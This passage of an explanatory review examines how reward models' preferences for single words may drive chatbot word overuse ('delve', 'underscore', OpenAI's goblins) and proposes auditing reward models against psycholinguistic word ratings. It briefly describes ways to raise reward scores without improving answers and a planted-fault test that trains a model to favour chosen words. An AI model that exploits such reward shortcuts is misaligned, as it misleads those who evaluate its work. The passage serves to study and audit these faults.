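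Many papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty instead. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), for example, derives the same formula with $e^{r/\beta}$. In that notation, a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the reward by ten, which raises the odds in the example to more than 100 million to one.

The table adds two unpopular answers, C and D, to the invented example.

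| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, $\beta=1$ | New probability, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2 | 30% | 6.3% |
| B | 20% | 0 | 16% | 20.7% |
| C | 5% | −4 | 0.08% | 3.5% |
| D | 5% | −8 | 0.001% | 2.3% |
| All others | 65% | 0 | 53% | 67.2% |

With $\beta=1$, C and D both almost disappear, although the gap between their rewards is twice the gap between A and B. Differences at the top of a reward ranking therefore affect a chatbot's answers much more than differences at the bottom. Christian and colleagues use this to argue that the highest-scoring tokens will appear most in a finished model, but they didn't train a chatbot against any of the ten reward models to check. The argument also holds only if the reward is fairly strong. With $\beta=0.1$, C and D still appear, and the difference between them is visible.

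Very unlikely tokens hardly matter either. If the starting model gives a token once in a trillion answers, the token's reward must be 26 points higher than B's for it to become as likely as B at $\beta=1$. In R-Gem-2B, even "love" scored less than 10 points above the average token. A larger $\beta$ reduces the required gap in theory, but a chatbot usually learns from answers it produces during training, so a token that never comes up is never rewarded.

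A very strong reward causes a different problem. R-Lla-3B scored "freedom" 1.08 points above "love", which predicts that about a quarter of labellers would still choose "love". If the starting model used both words equally often, $\beta=1$ would reproduce that split, but $\beta=10$ would make "freedom" about 49,000 times as likely as "love". *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", because the model's output almost never reflects what the minority prefers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason to expect this collapse when the penalty is weak. A language model can learn to repeat one acceptable answer more easily than to keep many acceptable answers in the right proportions.

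Reward models' preference for frequent words could also compound during training. Christian and colleagues leave open how this preference interacts with the penalty, but we can calculate the effect from the formula if the preference leaks from the base model. If the reward includes a term $\lambda\log\pi_{\text{base}}$, the new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1+\beta\lambda}$ times the effect of the remaining reward. With $\beta\lambda=0.5$, a word that starts four times as likely as another with the same remaining reward ends up eight times as likely.

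### Words in longer answers

In ordinary writing, a reward model scores the whole answer, and no word has a reward of its own. The formula then predicts that the share of answers containing a word $w$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(w)}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\mid w\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the starting model's answers to the prompt, and the upper one includes only answers that contain $w$. A word becomes more common if the answers around it score well, whether or not anyone likes the word. "Additionally" could spread just because long, orderly answers use it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models give too much credit for length, list formatting and jargon, so there is plenty for a word to ride on.

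### "Delve" and other overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024 and picked out 50 words whose use had jumped for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones. It used 21 of the 50 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", more often than human authors did.

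These words were much less common in news, Wikipedia or other collections of research abstracts, so ordinary training text is an unlikely source. The researchers also found no sign that a regional variety of English favours them, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian labellers.

To look for an effect of later training, the researchers measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were about the next word in human and ChatGPT abstracts. The pretrained version was about equally uncertain with both (1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's). The chat version was less uncertain with ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89) than with human ones (1.05). Something after pretraining had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but that style involves much more than 21 words.

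Their first experiment with raters was inconclusive. They recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Raters chose abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence about eight percentage points less often than chance. For the other abstracts, raters slightly preferred the versions with overused words, but the difference was well within the range of chance. ChatGPT had been told to work the words in, which may have made some of the abstracts worse.

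Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a better design, in which the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the pretrained version to 124.9 in the instruction-tuned version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced", more than 8,000%, is very imprecise because the pretrained version wrote the word only about once in 2.3 million words. But the direction is clear, since the instruction-tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the pretrained version did, and it also used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did.

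For the second rater experiment, Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract. The researchers paired versions that had many of these words with versions of similar length that had few. They left out the best-known examples, such as "delve". They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire labellers in poorer countries. After excluding careless raters, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

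The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it compares the preference with 0% instead of the 50% expected by chance. Based on that analysis's margin of error, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, which would not normally count as significant.

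The preference also looks too small to explain the overuse by itself. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With a gap that small, $\beta$ would have to be about 35 to multiply the use of "underscore" by 29, as in Llama. A reward model may exaggerate labellers' preferences, but then their choices are only part of the explanation. "Nuanced" fits even less well, since raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and suspect that the word had begun to stand out as a sign of AI writing.

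Newer models still overuse certain words, in English and other languages, though the words change. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini finish up to 100,000 news sentences in each language. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of its continuations and 16 of the human originals, and similar verbs were overused in 24 of the 34 languages. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found a much weaker preference for "delve" in GPT-5 than in earlier GPT models. Neither study compares a model before and after preference training, so neither can show whether that training causes the overuse.

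### Example answers or preferences?

The instruction-tuned Llama was trained on example answers as well as preferences. Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse to preferences because they know of no evidence that training on example answers contributes to it, but a later study provides some.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The format resembles an exhaustive token search, except that the models choose the answer. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity". A preference for common words can't explain that, because "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models gave.

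Parikh also tested open models saved after each stage of training. The table shows the results for OLMo 3.1 32B.

| Stage | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word | Answers matching the most common answer of the 105 models, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0% | 23% |
| Example answers | 14% | 54% |
| Preference pairs | 7% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2% | 57% |

"Serendipity" first appeared during training on example answers, and the later stages made it rarer. Two smaller models never gave the word, but their answers across all 96 prompts also moved towards the common ones mainly during training on examples. Some of that change is just the models learning to answer a question at all. Among a handful of popular answers to each prompt, the pretrained models already ranked the most common one first in 56–68% of categories.

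This doesn't refute Juzek and Ward, because picking a word is a different task from writing an abstract. But it does mean that comparing a pretrained model with a finished chatbot can't show that a reward caused the difference. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a contrastive construction that chatbots overuse in Mandarin and found 2.4 to 8.7 uses per 10,000 characters in commercial models, against 0.9 in human text. Ten of 12 open models, saved at various stages of training, were below 0.5. Only two of the 12 had been through preference training, but training on ordinary example answers evidently doesn't always produce such habits either.

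### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest link between a reward and a word comes from OpenAI, which could inspect its own training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction alone could have caused some of this difference, so OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned them.

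The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the effect grew because some of the model's rewarded answers that mentioned goblins were reused as example answers in later training, which made the next model more likely to use the word. It found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

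This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two finished models, because OpenAI examined the reward itself. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised the reward. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in the same answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself makes a difference. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs, like the ones Christian and colleagues studied, or from another kind of grader.

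### Does the writing become more positive?

If reward models favour pleasant words, language models should write more positive text after preference training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, had models complete sentences about racial and religious groups, such as "The Atheist man was very". For every group, an automatic classifier rated the completions of preference-trained models as much more positive than those of plain language models. However, the classifier was unreliable, and gave a score near zero to a respectful sentence about an atheist who was sceptical of religious dogma.

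The same paper found that preference-trained models were less than a tenth as likely as plain ones to complete sentences like "The CEO was a" with a gendered term. This bears on the worry about erasure because it suggests that preference training can make some words for people rarer. However, avoiding an unnecessary mention of gender is different from leaving a group out of its own history.

The increase in positivity may be specific to sensitive subjects. When Llama 3.1 rewrote human arguments in *CLEAR* (2025), 335 texts became noticeably more negative and 211 more positive, and the average moved slightly towards neutral. This is weak evidence about preference training, because the original texts were already mildly positive and the comparison is with human writers, not a pretrained model. Neither study used word norms. Researchers could look up the valence and arousal ratings of the 814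 words that Juzek and Ward identified to see whether the words that became more common were pleasant, exciting or neither.

### Could word scores have predicted any of this?

Some words clearly become more common during chatbot training, and in OpenAI's case a reward was at least partly responsible. But no published study appears to have scored single words with a reward model, used that reward model to train a language model, and then checked which words became more common.

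The scores collected so far are probably poor predictors of which words appear in language models' writing. "Nuanced", "underscore" and "goblin" are all bad answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a search with that prompt would not have flagged them. The goblin reward also applied to one style of conversation, so a researcher would have had to include that style in the prompt to detect it.

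To test this directly, someone could train two copies of the same small open language model, one against R-Gem-2B and one against R-Lla-3B, and ask both for the greatest thing ever. If training reaches the theoretical optimum, plotting each answer's change in log probability against its reward score should give a straight line with slope $\beta$. It would be harder to have both copies write a few thousand ordinary answers and count how often "love" and "freedom" appear. The single-word scores would have predictive validity if the copy trained against R-Lla-3B also used "freedom" more often in essays and advice. If it did so only when asked for the greatest thing ever, the scores would be of little use for predicting a chatbot's normal writing.

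## Can word ratings validate or audit a reward model?

Researchers could compare reward scores with word ratings to validate a reward model, which means checking whether it measures people's preferences between answers as intended. They could also use the comparison to audit the model for specific faults, such as a penalty on ordinary medical words. Word ratings are weak evidence for validation, because pleasant words don't necessarily make a good answer, but they can show an auditor where to look.

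An audit can compare a model's predictions with a measure of something the model was not built to predict. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes an example from US health care, where providers used models that predicted patients' future costs to decide who would benefit most from extra care. Researchers compared one model's predictions with the patients' actual health, which the model did not use. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because unequal access to care had made their past costs unequal. No one would have expected predicted costs to match health perfectly, but the comparison still exposed a serious fault.

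### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Psychologists developed the standard tests of whether a measure works. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines convergent validity as agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing, and reliability as agreement between very similar ways. A reward model that ranks words the same way under two wordings of one question is therefore reliable, but its ranking could still be wrong.

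Discriminant validity requires that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at .23 to .31, but each correlated more highly, at .31 to .48, with a part of an ordinary mental alertness test that used the same kind of task. The scores therefore gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

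Jacobs and Wallach define predictive validity as whether a measure predicts related things that did not go into it. They distinguish this from accuracy on new data of the same kind, which is what reward model developers usually report. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes the traditional test, which counts how often a model scores the preferred answer higher in a fixed set of pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* notes that some researchers also want to know whether training against the reward model produces a better chatbot, a question closer to predictive validity.

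The table applies the three concepts to reward scores for single words.

| Kind of validity | Suitable evidence | What word ratings can add |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | People choose the better of two words as an answer to the same prompt, and the scores agree | Little, because valence is a different thing |
| Discriminant | Scores predict people's choices better than they predict valence | The valence ratings needed for the comparison |
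| Predictive | Scores predict which words become more common in a chatbot trained on them | A description of the words that changed |

It is hard to say how high a correlation with valence would be too high for discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a common check, which tests whether a tool meant to measure one thing predicts outcomes related to something else equally well, but notes that it has no principled cut-off. Some correlation with valence is desirable under a positive prompt.

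Researchers who use language models as measuring instruments often check only one aspect of validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 such tasks. Researchers reported some validation for 42 of them and checked convergent validity in 38. In 28 of the 42, they checked only one aspect.

Even if a reward model agreed perfectly with labellers, their choices might not reflect stable preferences, because a labeller with no real opinion still has to pick an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers have put great effort into learning from labellers' choices and much less into checking whether those choices reflect stable preferences. Word ratings can't settle that question, because a rater with no feelings about "bottle" also has to pick a number.

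### More than one trait and more than one method

Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For a reward model, the traits could be pleasantness and excitement, and the methods could be human ratings and reward scores. The reward scores would come from two new prompts, one asking for the most pleasant thing ever and the other for the most exciting. In this example, −.19 is the correlation between valence and arousal in Warriner and colleagues' ratings, and the other numbers are invented.

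| | Human valence | Human arousal | Reward score, "most pleasant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arousal | −.19 | | |
| Reward score, "most pleasant" | .55 | −.10 | |
| Reward score, "most exciting" | .45 | .20 | .80 |

Each set of reward scores should correlate most with the matching human rating. The "most pleasant" scores do, correlating at .55 with valence and −.10 with arousal, but the "most exciting" scores correlate at .45 with valence and only .20 with arousal. The two sets of reward scores also correlate at .80 with each other, which is another bad sign because people's ratings of pleasantness and excitement are only weakly related. A researcher who had calculated only the .55 correlation would have thought the reward model was doing well.

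Campbell and Fiske found that most published studies contained only a fragment of such a matrix, often a single trait measured in two ways. The existing comparisons of reward scores with sentiment lexicons are also fragments, because they include a positive and a negative prompt but only one trait, sentiment.

### Why word ratings are attractive

Word ratings are largely independent of the data that reward models learn from. For example, the people who rated words for Warriner and colleagues in 2013 saw no chatbot answers. A reward model's agreement with word ratings is therefore much more informative than its agreement with another reward model, since both models may have learned the same mistake from similar preference data. Jacobs and Wallach give a comparable warning about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developers counted arrests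 as crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, which would give a false sense of security.

The human ratings are not completely independent of the models, because the word lists are public and the base models' pretraining data may include them. A reward model that scores "happiness" above "murder" is probably not reproducing a memorized list, but a language model that answers a survey question with a number might be.

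Using word ratings also takes little work, because psychologists have already collected and checked them for thousands of words. A researcher only has to run the model. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, propose using these ratings to test how well language models match people. They point out that new human surveys take a lot of work, and that using one language model to judge another raises the same question about the judge.

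The number of words matters more for an audit than for validation. A regression on thousands of rated words gives each word its own error, so an auditor can check whether the largest errors share a subject, such as medicine or religion. An accuracy of 90% on benchmark pairs does not show whether the pairs the model gets wrong have a subject in common.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a good answer need not be a pleasant word. "Vaccination" is a defensible answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, though few people find the thought of it pleasant. For most prompts, pleasantness is irrelevant. The capital of Australia is "Canberra", however people feel about the word. A higher correlation with valence therefore can't be treated as always better. The objection is weaker against an audit, where the researcher compares words with similar ratings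 and asks why one of them scores much lower. Subtracting "worst thing" scores from "best thing" scores also removes some of the effect of whatever makes a word a poor answer to both questions.

Another objection is that reward models learn from answers of several sentences or paragraphs, so their scores for single words may mean little. Christian and colleagues reply that their 2026 results were consistent across 54 prompts and that their earlier searches for longer answers gave similar patterns. However, the 54 prompts are all versions of the same two questions.

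Christian and colleagues found the longer answers by running the optimisation search described earlier on R-Gem-2B. For "greatest thing ever", the best results contained "LIFE" and "LOVE", and for "worst thing ever" they contained "regret" and "despair". When the prompt didn't ask for one word, a search for the best thing produced a garbled sentence containing "authentic Love". As with single tokens, program code scored badly on both questions, and noncommittal answers scored well.

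This support is encouraging but limited. The researchers searched for extreme scores, so the results resemble ordinary training data no more than single words do. They also didn't test whether the effects of sentiment and framing hold for longer answers.

One result strengthens the objection. "LOVE" scored 4.56 alone and 9.05 between the asterisks that mark bold text. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a labeller would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, which is hard to believe. The size of a gap between one-word answers therefore shouldn't be taken literally.

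Reward model scores also seem to depend little on whether a single word is a grammatical answer. R-Gem-2B scored "miraculous" above "miracle", and in 2026 Christian and colleagues found similar trends whether they scored only nouns or included verbs and adjectives. This makes it easier to use a whole word list, but it also suggests that the scores partly reflect a loose association between the word and the question rather than how well the word answers it.

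Word ratings also average over people who disagree, as men and women do about sexual terms. Auditors can use separate averages for each group where these exist, and treat words with widely spread ratings cautiously. Preference data has the same problem, since a reward model usually learns one score from many labellers. *Personalized RewardBench* criticises existing benchmarks for relying on general standards of quality and overlooking differences between users' preferences. Comparing a reward model's scores with average word ratings can't reveal the disagreement among people behind either.

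Finally, a reward model that matched valence perfectly might only be a sentiment detector, which would prefer a cheerful wrong answer to a sober correct one. A researcher can test for this with ordinary preference pairs by averaging the valence of the words in each answer and counting how often labellers preferred the more pleasant answer. The important pairs are those in which labellers preferred the less pleasant answer. A sentiment detector would get nearly all of these wrong, while a good reward model should get most of them right.

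A match with the published valence ratings would also stop being independent evidence if developers trained reward models to produce it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in US school districts, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test by judging them on their students' test scores.

### What language models have learned about the same words

A reward model might misrank a word because its base model never learned what the word means. An auditor can check this by getting word ratings from the base model. If those ratings agree with the human ratings but the reward scores don't, the misranking has some other cause.

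Large language models can rate valence and arousal much as people do. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave five models the same rating tasks people had done, with 20 runs per model. On the ANEW words, ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with human ratings at .90 for valence and .79 for arousal. Across all models and all word and image datasets, arousal correlations ranged from .59 to .81.

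The 20 runs of the language model varied less than human raters did, so repeated runs do not replace a sample of people. The researchers also had to drop items that triggered a model's content filter. In an audit of taboo words, that could remove the most relevant words.

Smaller models gave less consistent results. Conde and colleagues tested eight models on ratings of 5,553 words for qualities such as valence, arousal and concreteness, and on ratings of 39,707 words for their connection to the senses. They took the model's probability for each point on the scale and calculated the expected rating,

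$$\hat{v}(w)=\sum_k k\,P(k\mid w).$$

If a model splits its probability equally between 7 and 8, for example, its rating is 7.5. The models generally matched people better on valence and arousal than on dominance, and worst on the senses.

Two of their examples show why a bad rating doesn't prove that a model failed to learn a word's meaning. People rated "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42, but Llama 3.2 3B, the base model of R-Lla-3B, gave them 4.73 and 4.50. Google's Gemma 2 9B rated the connection between "lemon" and taste at 0.01 out of 5, while people rated it 4.45. Gemma has surely learned from text that lemons taste sour, so it probably failed at the rating task rather than at the meaning of the word.

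Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, avoid the rating task altogether. Their method gives a language model a sentence that begins "These words are associated:", followed by the target word and "and". It then measures how likely the model is to continue with each word from a set $C$ of pleasant and unpleasant words. If $z(u,t)$ is the model's raw prediction score for continuing with $u$ after target $t$, the relative probability is

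$$p(u,t)=\frac{e^{z(u,t)}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{z(c,t)}}.$$

The valence measure compares these probabilities between the pleasant and unpleasant words. It needs no instruction tuning, so it also works on pretrained models.

For 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness, the measure's rank correlation with human ratings was .70 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, .71 for its pretrained version and .67 for GPT-2, a much older model with only 124 million parameters. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the measure also correlated at .73 with the pleasantness ratings the model wrote when asked. The GPT-2 result may be slightly inflated, because Hodel and colleagues chose their sentence templates partly by how well they worked on that model. Still, if a model as small as GPT-2 has learned this much about pleasantness, lack of knowledge about common words probably doesn't explain why a modern reward model's scores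 differ from human ratings.

Arousal needs more care. *Machine individuality* collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open models on 14 qualities of words and divided the variation into four parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th rating of word $i$ by model $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\tau_i$ is the effect of word $i$ shared across models, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s overall tendency to rate words high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s particular deviation on word $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. The $\iota_{ij}$ term accounted for 4.8% of the variation in valence ratings but 22.6% in arousal ratings.

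An auditor can therefore replace the base model with a different language model when checking valence, but should use the reward model's own base model for arousal. Averaging five ratings also matched human ratings slightly better than the model's single most likely answer did. Averaged over the 14 qualities, the models' correlations with human ratings ranged from only .48 to .67, so a good result for valence doesn't mean every other rating will be as good.

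The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of model. The estimates that *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* derived from internal representations matched human arousal ratings far less closely than GPT-4o's direct answers did. An auditor should try several methods before concluding that a base model lacks the information. None of these studies asked language models to rate words for taboo, so an auditor would have to test that separately.

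The base model's ratings also leave open whether the reward model kept what its base model had learned. One way to check is to ask the reward model about the word. Let $x_w$ be a prompt that asks whether the word $w$ is pleasant or unpleasant. The difference

$$k(w)=r(x_w,\text{"pleasant"})-r(x_w,\text{"unpleasant"})$$

compares two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, $k(w)$ is the log odds that a labeller would prefer "pleasant", which makes it comparable between words. If $k(w)$ follows human valence but the "best thing" scores do not, the reward model can still tell which words are pleasant, and the disagreement must come from how it scores them as answers.

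### Testing the audit with a planted fault

An audit that finds no fault is reassuring only if it would have detected one. Christian and colleagues checked this for one of their own methods in 2026. They chose ten words from a dictionary's list of authority virtues, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and trained Gemma 2 2B to give them as answers to questions about the best thing ever. Training consisted of 50 passes through 360 examples, which paired each word with 36 prompts. The trained model answered each of the nine held-out prompts with one of the ten words.

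The researchers then compared the altered model with the original using eight formulas based on the two models' token probabilities. Four put all ten planted words in their top ten when the test conversation had the training format. When the format differed, two formulas did best, including the mixture-weighted log ratio that the researchers adopted. That formula was also specific, giving scores of about zero to words from the dictionary's other categories.

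This shows that the formula can detect a strong, deliberate change, but it does not show that word ratings can detect a fault in a reward model. The test compared probabilities from two language models and did not involve reward scores. The planted preference was also extreme, since the model gave hardly any other answer. Accidental faults are likely to be much weaker.

The same design would work for reward models. A researcher could take a preference dataset, find the pairs in which only one answer contains any of ten chosen words, and mark the other answer as preferred every time. They would train one reward model on the altered data and several on the original data, with different random seeds. An auditor who didn't know which model was trained on the altered data would compare each model's scores with the word ratings. Repeating the test with 50%, 10% and 2% of those pairs altered would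 show how weak a fault the audit can detect.

The auditor uses the models trained on the original data to measure false alarms. Suppose the auditor scores 10,000 words and flags any that fall more than three standard deviations below their predicted score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the audit will flag about 13 or 14 words by chance. Even if it also catches all ten planted words, more than half of the flags will be false.

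### A worked audit

Suppose a company is choosing a reward model for a chatbot that answers health questions. An auditor first lists the groups of words to examine, such as words for sexual health, mental illness and groups of people. If the auditor chose the groups after seeing the scores, they could easily mistake noise for a pattern.

The auditor then scores all the rated words as answers to the positive and negative prompts and fits the regression described earlier, with valence, arousal, frequency and tabooness as predictors. Four results would be worth flagging.

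| Flag | Possible innocent explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A word scores far below its prediction under both positive and negative prompts | It has another meaning, or is a poor answer to any such question | Replace it with a synonym in full answers |
| A group of related words scores low on average | The group shares a grammatical form or subject that suits neither question | Compare it with a similar group in the same full answers |
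| A very unpleasant word outranks pleasant words as the best thing | Raters and the model had different meanings in mind | Use the word in sentences that make its meaning clear |
| Scores fall with tabooness under both kinds of prompt | The developer intended to discourage offensive language | Test answers that need the word, such as medical advice |

In this invented case, 20 sexual health words, including "erection" and "vagina", score on average 0.9 standard deviations below their predictions under both kinds of prompt. If the errors were independent, this average would have a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22, and would be about four standard errors below zero. But related words probably have related errors, so 0.22 is probably too small. A better test is to draw a thousand other groups of 20 related words with similar ratings and count how many fall at least as far below their predictions.

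The base model rates the same words much as people do, so a lack of knowledge about the words is unlikely to explain the low score. But the flag doesn't prove that the reward model is faulty. "Erection" is a strange answer to a question about the best or worst thing ever, and its low score doesn't mean a chatbot would avoid the word in medical advice. The flag also doesn't show what caused the low score.

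To find out whether the model penalises the word in realistic answers, the auditor writes 200 health questions and two versions of each answer, one that says "erection" and one that says "that problem". A language model could do the rewriting. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes a template that tells a language model to change only one attribute of an answer. The rewrites need checking, because they may also change the tone or length.

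Suppose the plain version scores 0.4 points lower on average. Some of the difference could come from the change in wording, so the auditor runs the same test on answers about joints, replacing "elbow" with "that joint". The plain version scores 0.3 points higher there. Naming the body part normally raises the score, so the sexual word seems to lower it by about 0.7 points.

The last step is to have patients and doctors choose between the versions. A gap of −0.4 means the reward model predicts that labellers would choose the plain version about 40% of the time. If patients and doctors choose it 70% of the time, the auditor has confirmed that the reward model is wrong about these answers. If they choose it 40% of the time, the reward model has predicted their preference correctly, and the company has to decide whether a medical chatbot should follow that preference. The word ratings help the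 auditor find a possible fault, but only this step tests the reward model against human preference.

Developers may be able to correct a confirmed fault. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used altered full answers to identify six possible ways to raise a reward score without improving the answer, including by making it look more complete or professional. Further training on examples based on these six ways improved the results of three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance. A word audit would probably miss such faults, because no single word makes an answer look professional. A reward model with no flagged words could still favour long, confident or flattering answers.

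### Judges that write verdicts

Some developers replace the reward model with a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, often with reasons. The validity concepts apply to these judges without change, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them this way. The word comparison needs adjustment because a written verdict contains no score.

An auditor can recover scores by having the judge compare words in pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to its choices. Ten thousand words make about 50 million pairs, so the auditor would have to sample them. Pairing each word with 20 others takes 100,000 comparisons, or 200,000 if each pair is shown in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. For an open model, the probabilities of the two possible verdicts would give a finer measure than the verdict alone.

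A practical advantage of judges is that the auditor can ask the same model to rate words for valence and to choose between them as answers. A judge's written reasons may also suggest what to test next, but they don't prove why it chose an answer. If a judge writes that "erection" is too informal, the auditor should still replace the word in full answers and see whether the verdict changes.

The follow-up with full answers works almost the same way for judges as for reward models, except that the auditor measures how often the judge picks each version instead of the difference in scores. The results apply only to the instructions the judge had during the test. A developer can make a judge stop penalising sexual words by adding a sentence about medical language to its instructions, so an auditor has to repeat the test whenever the instructions change.
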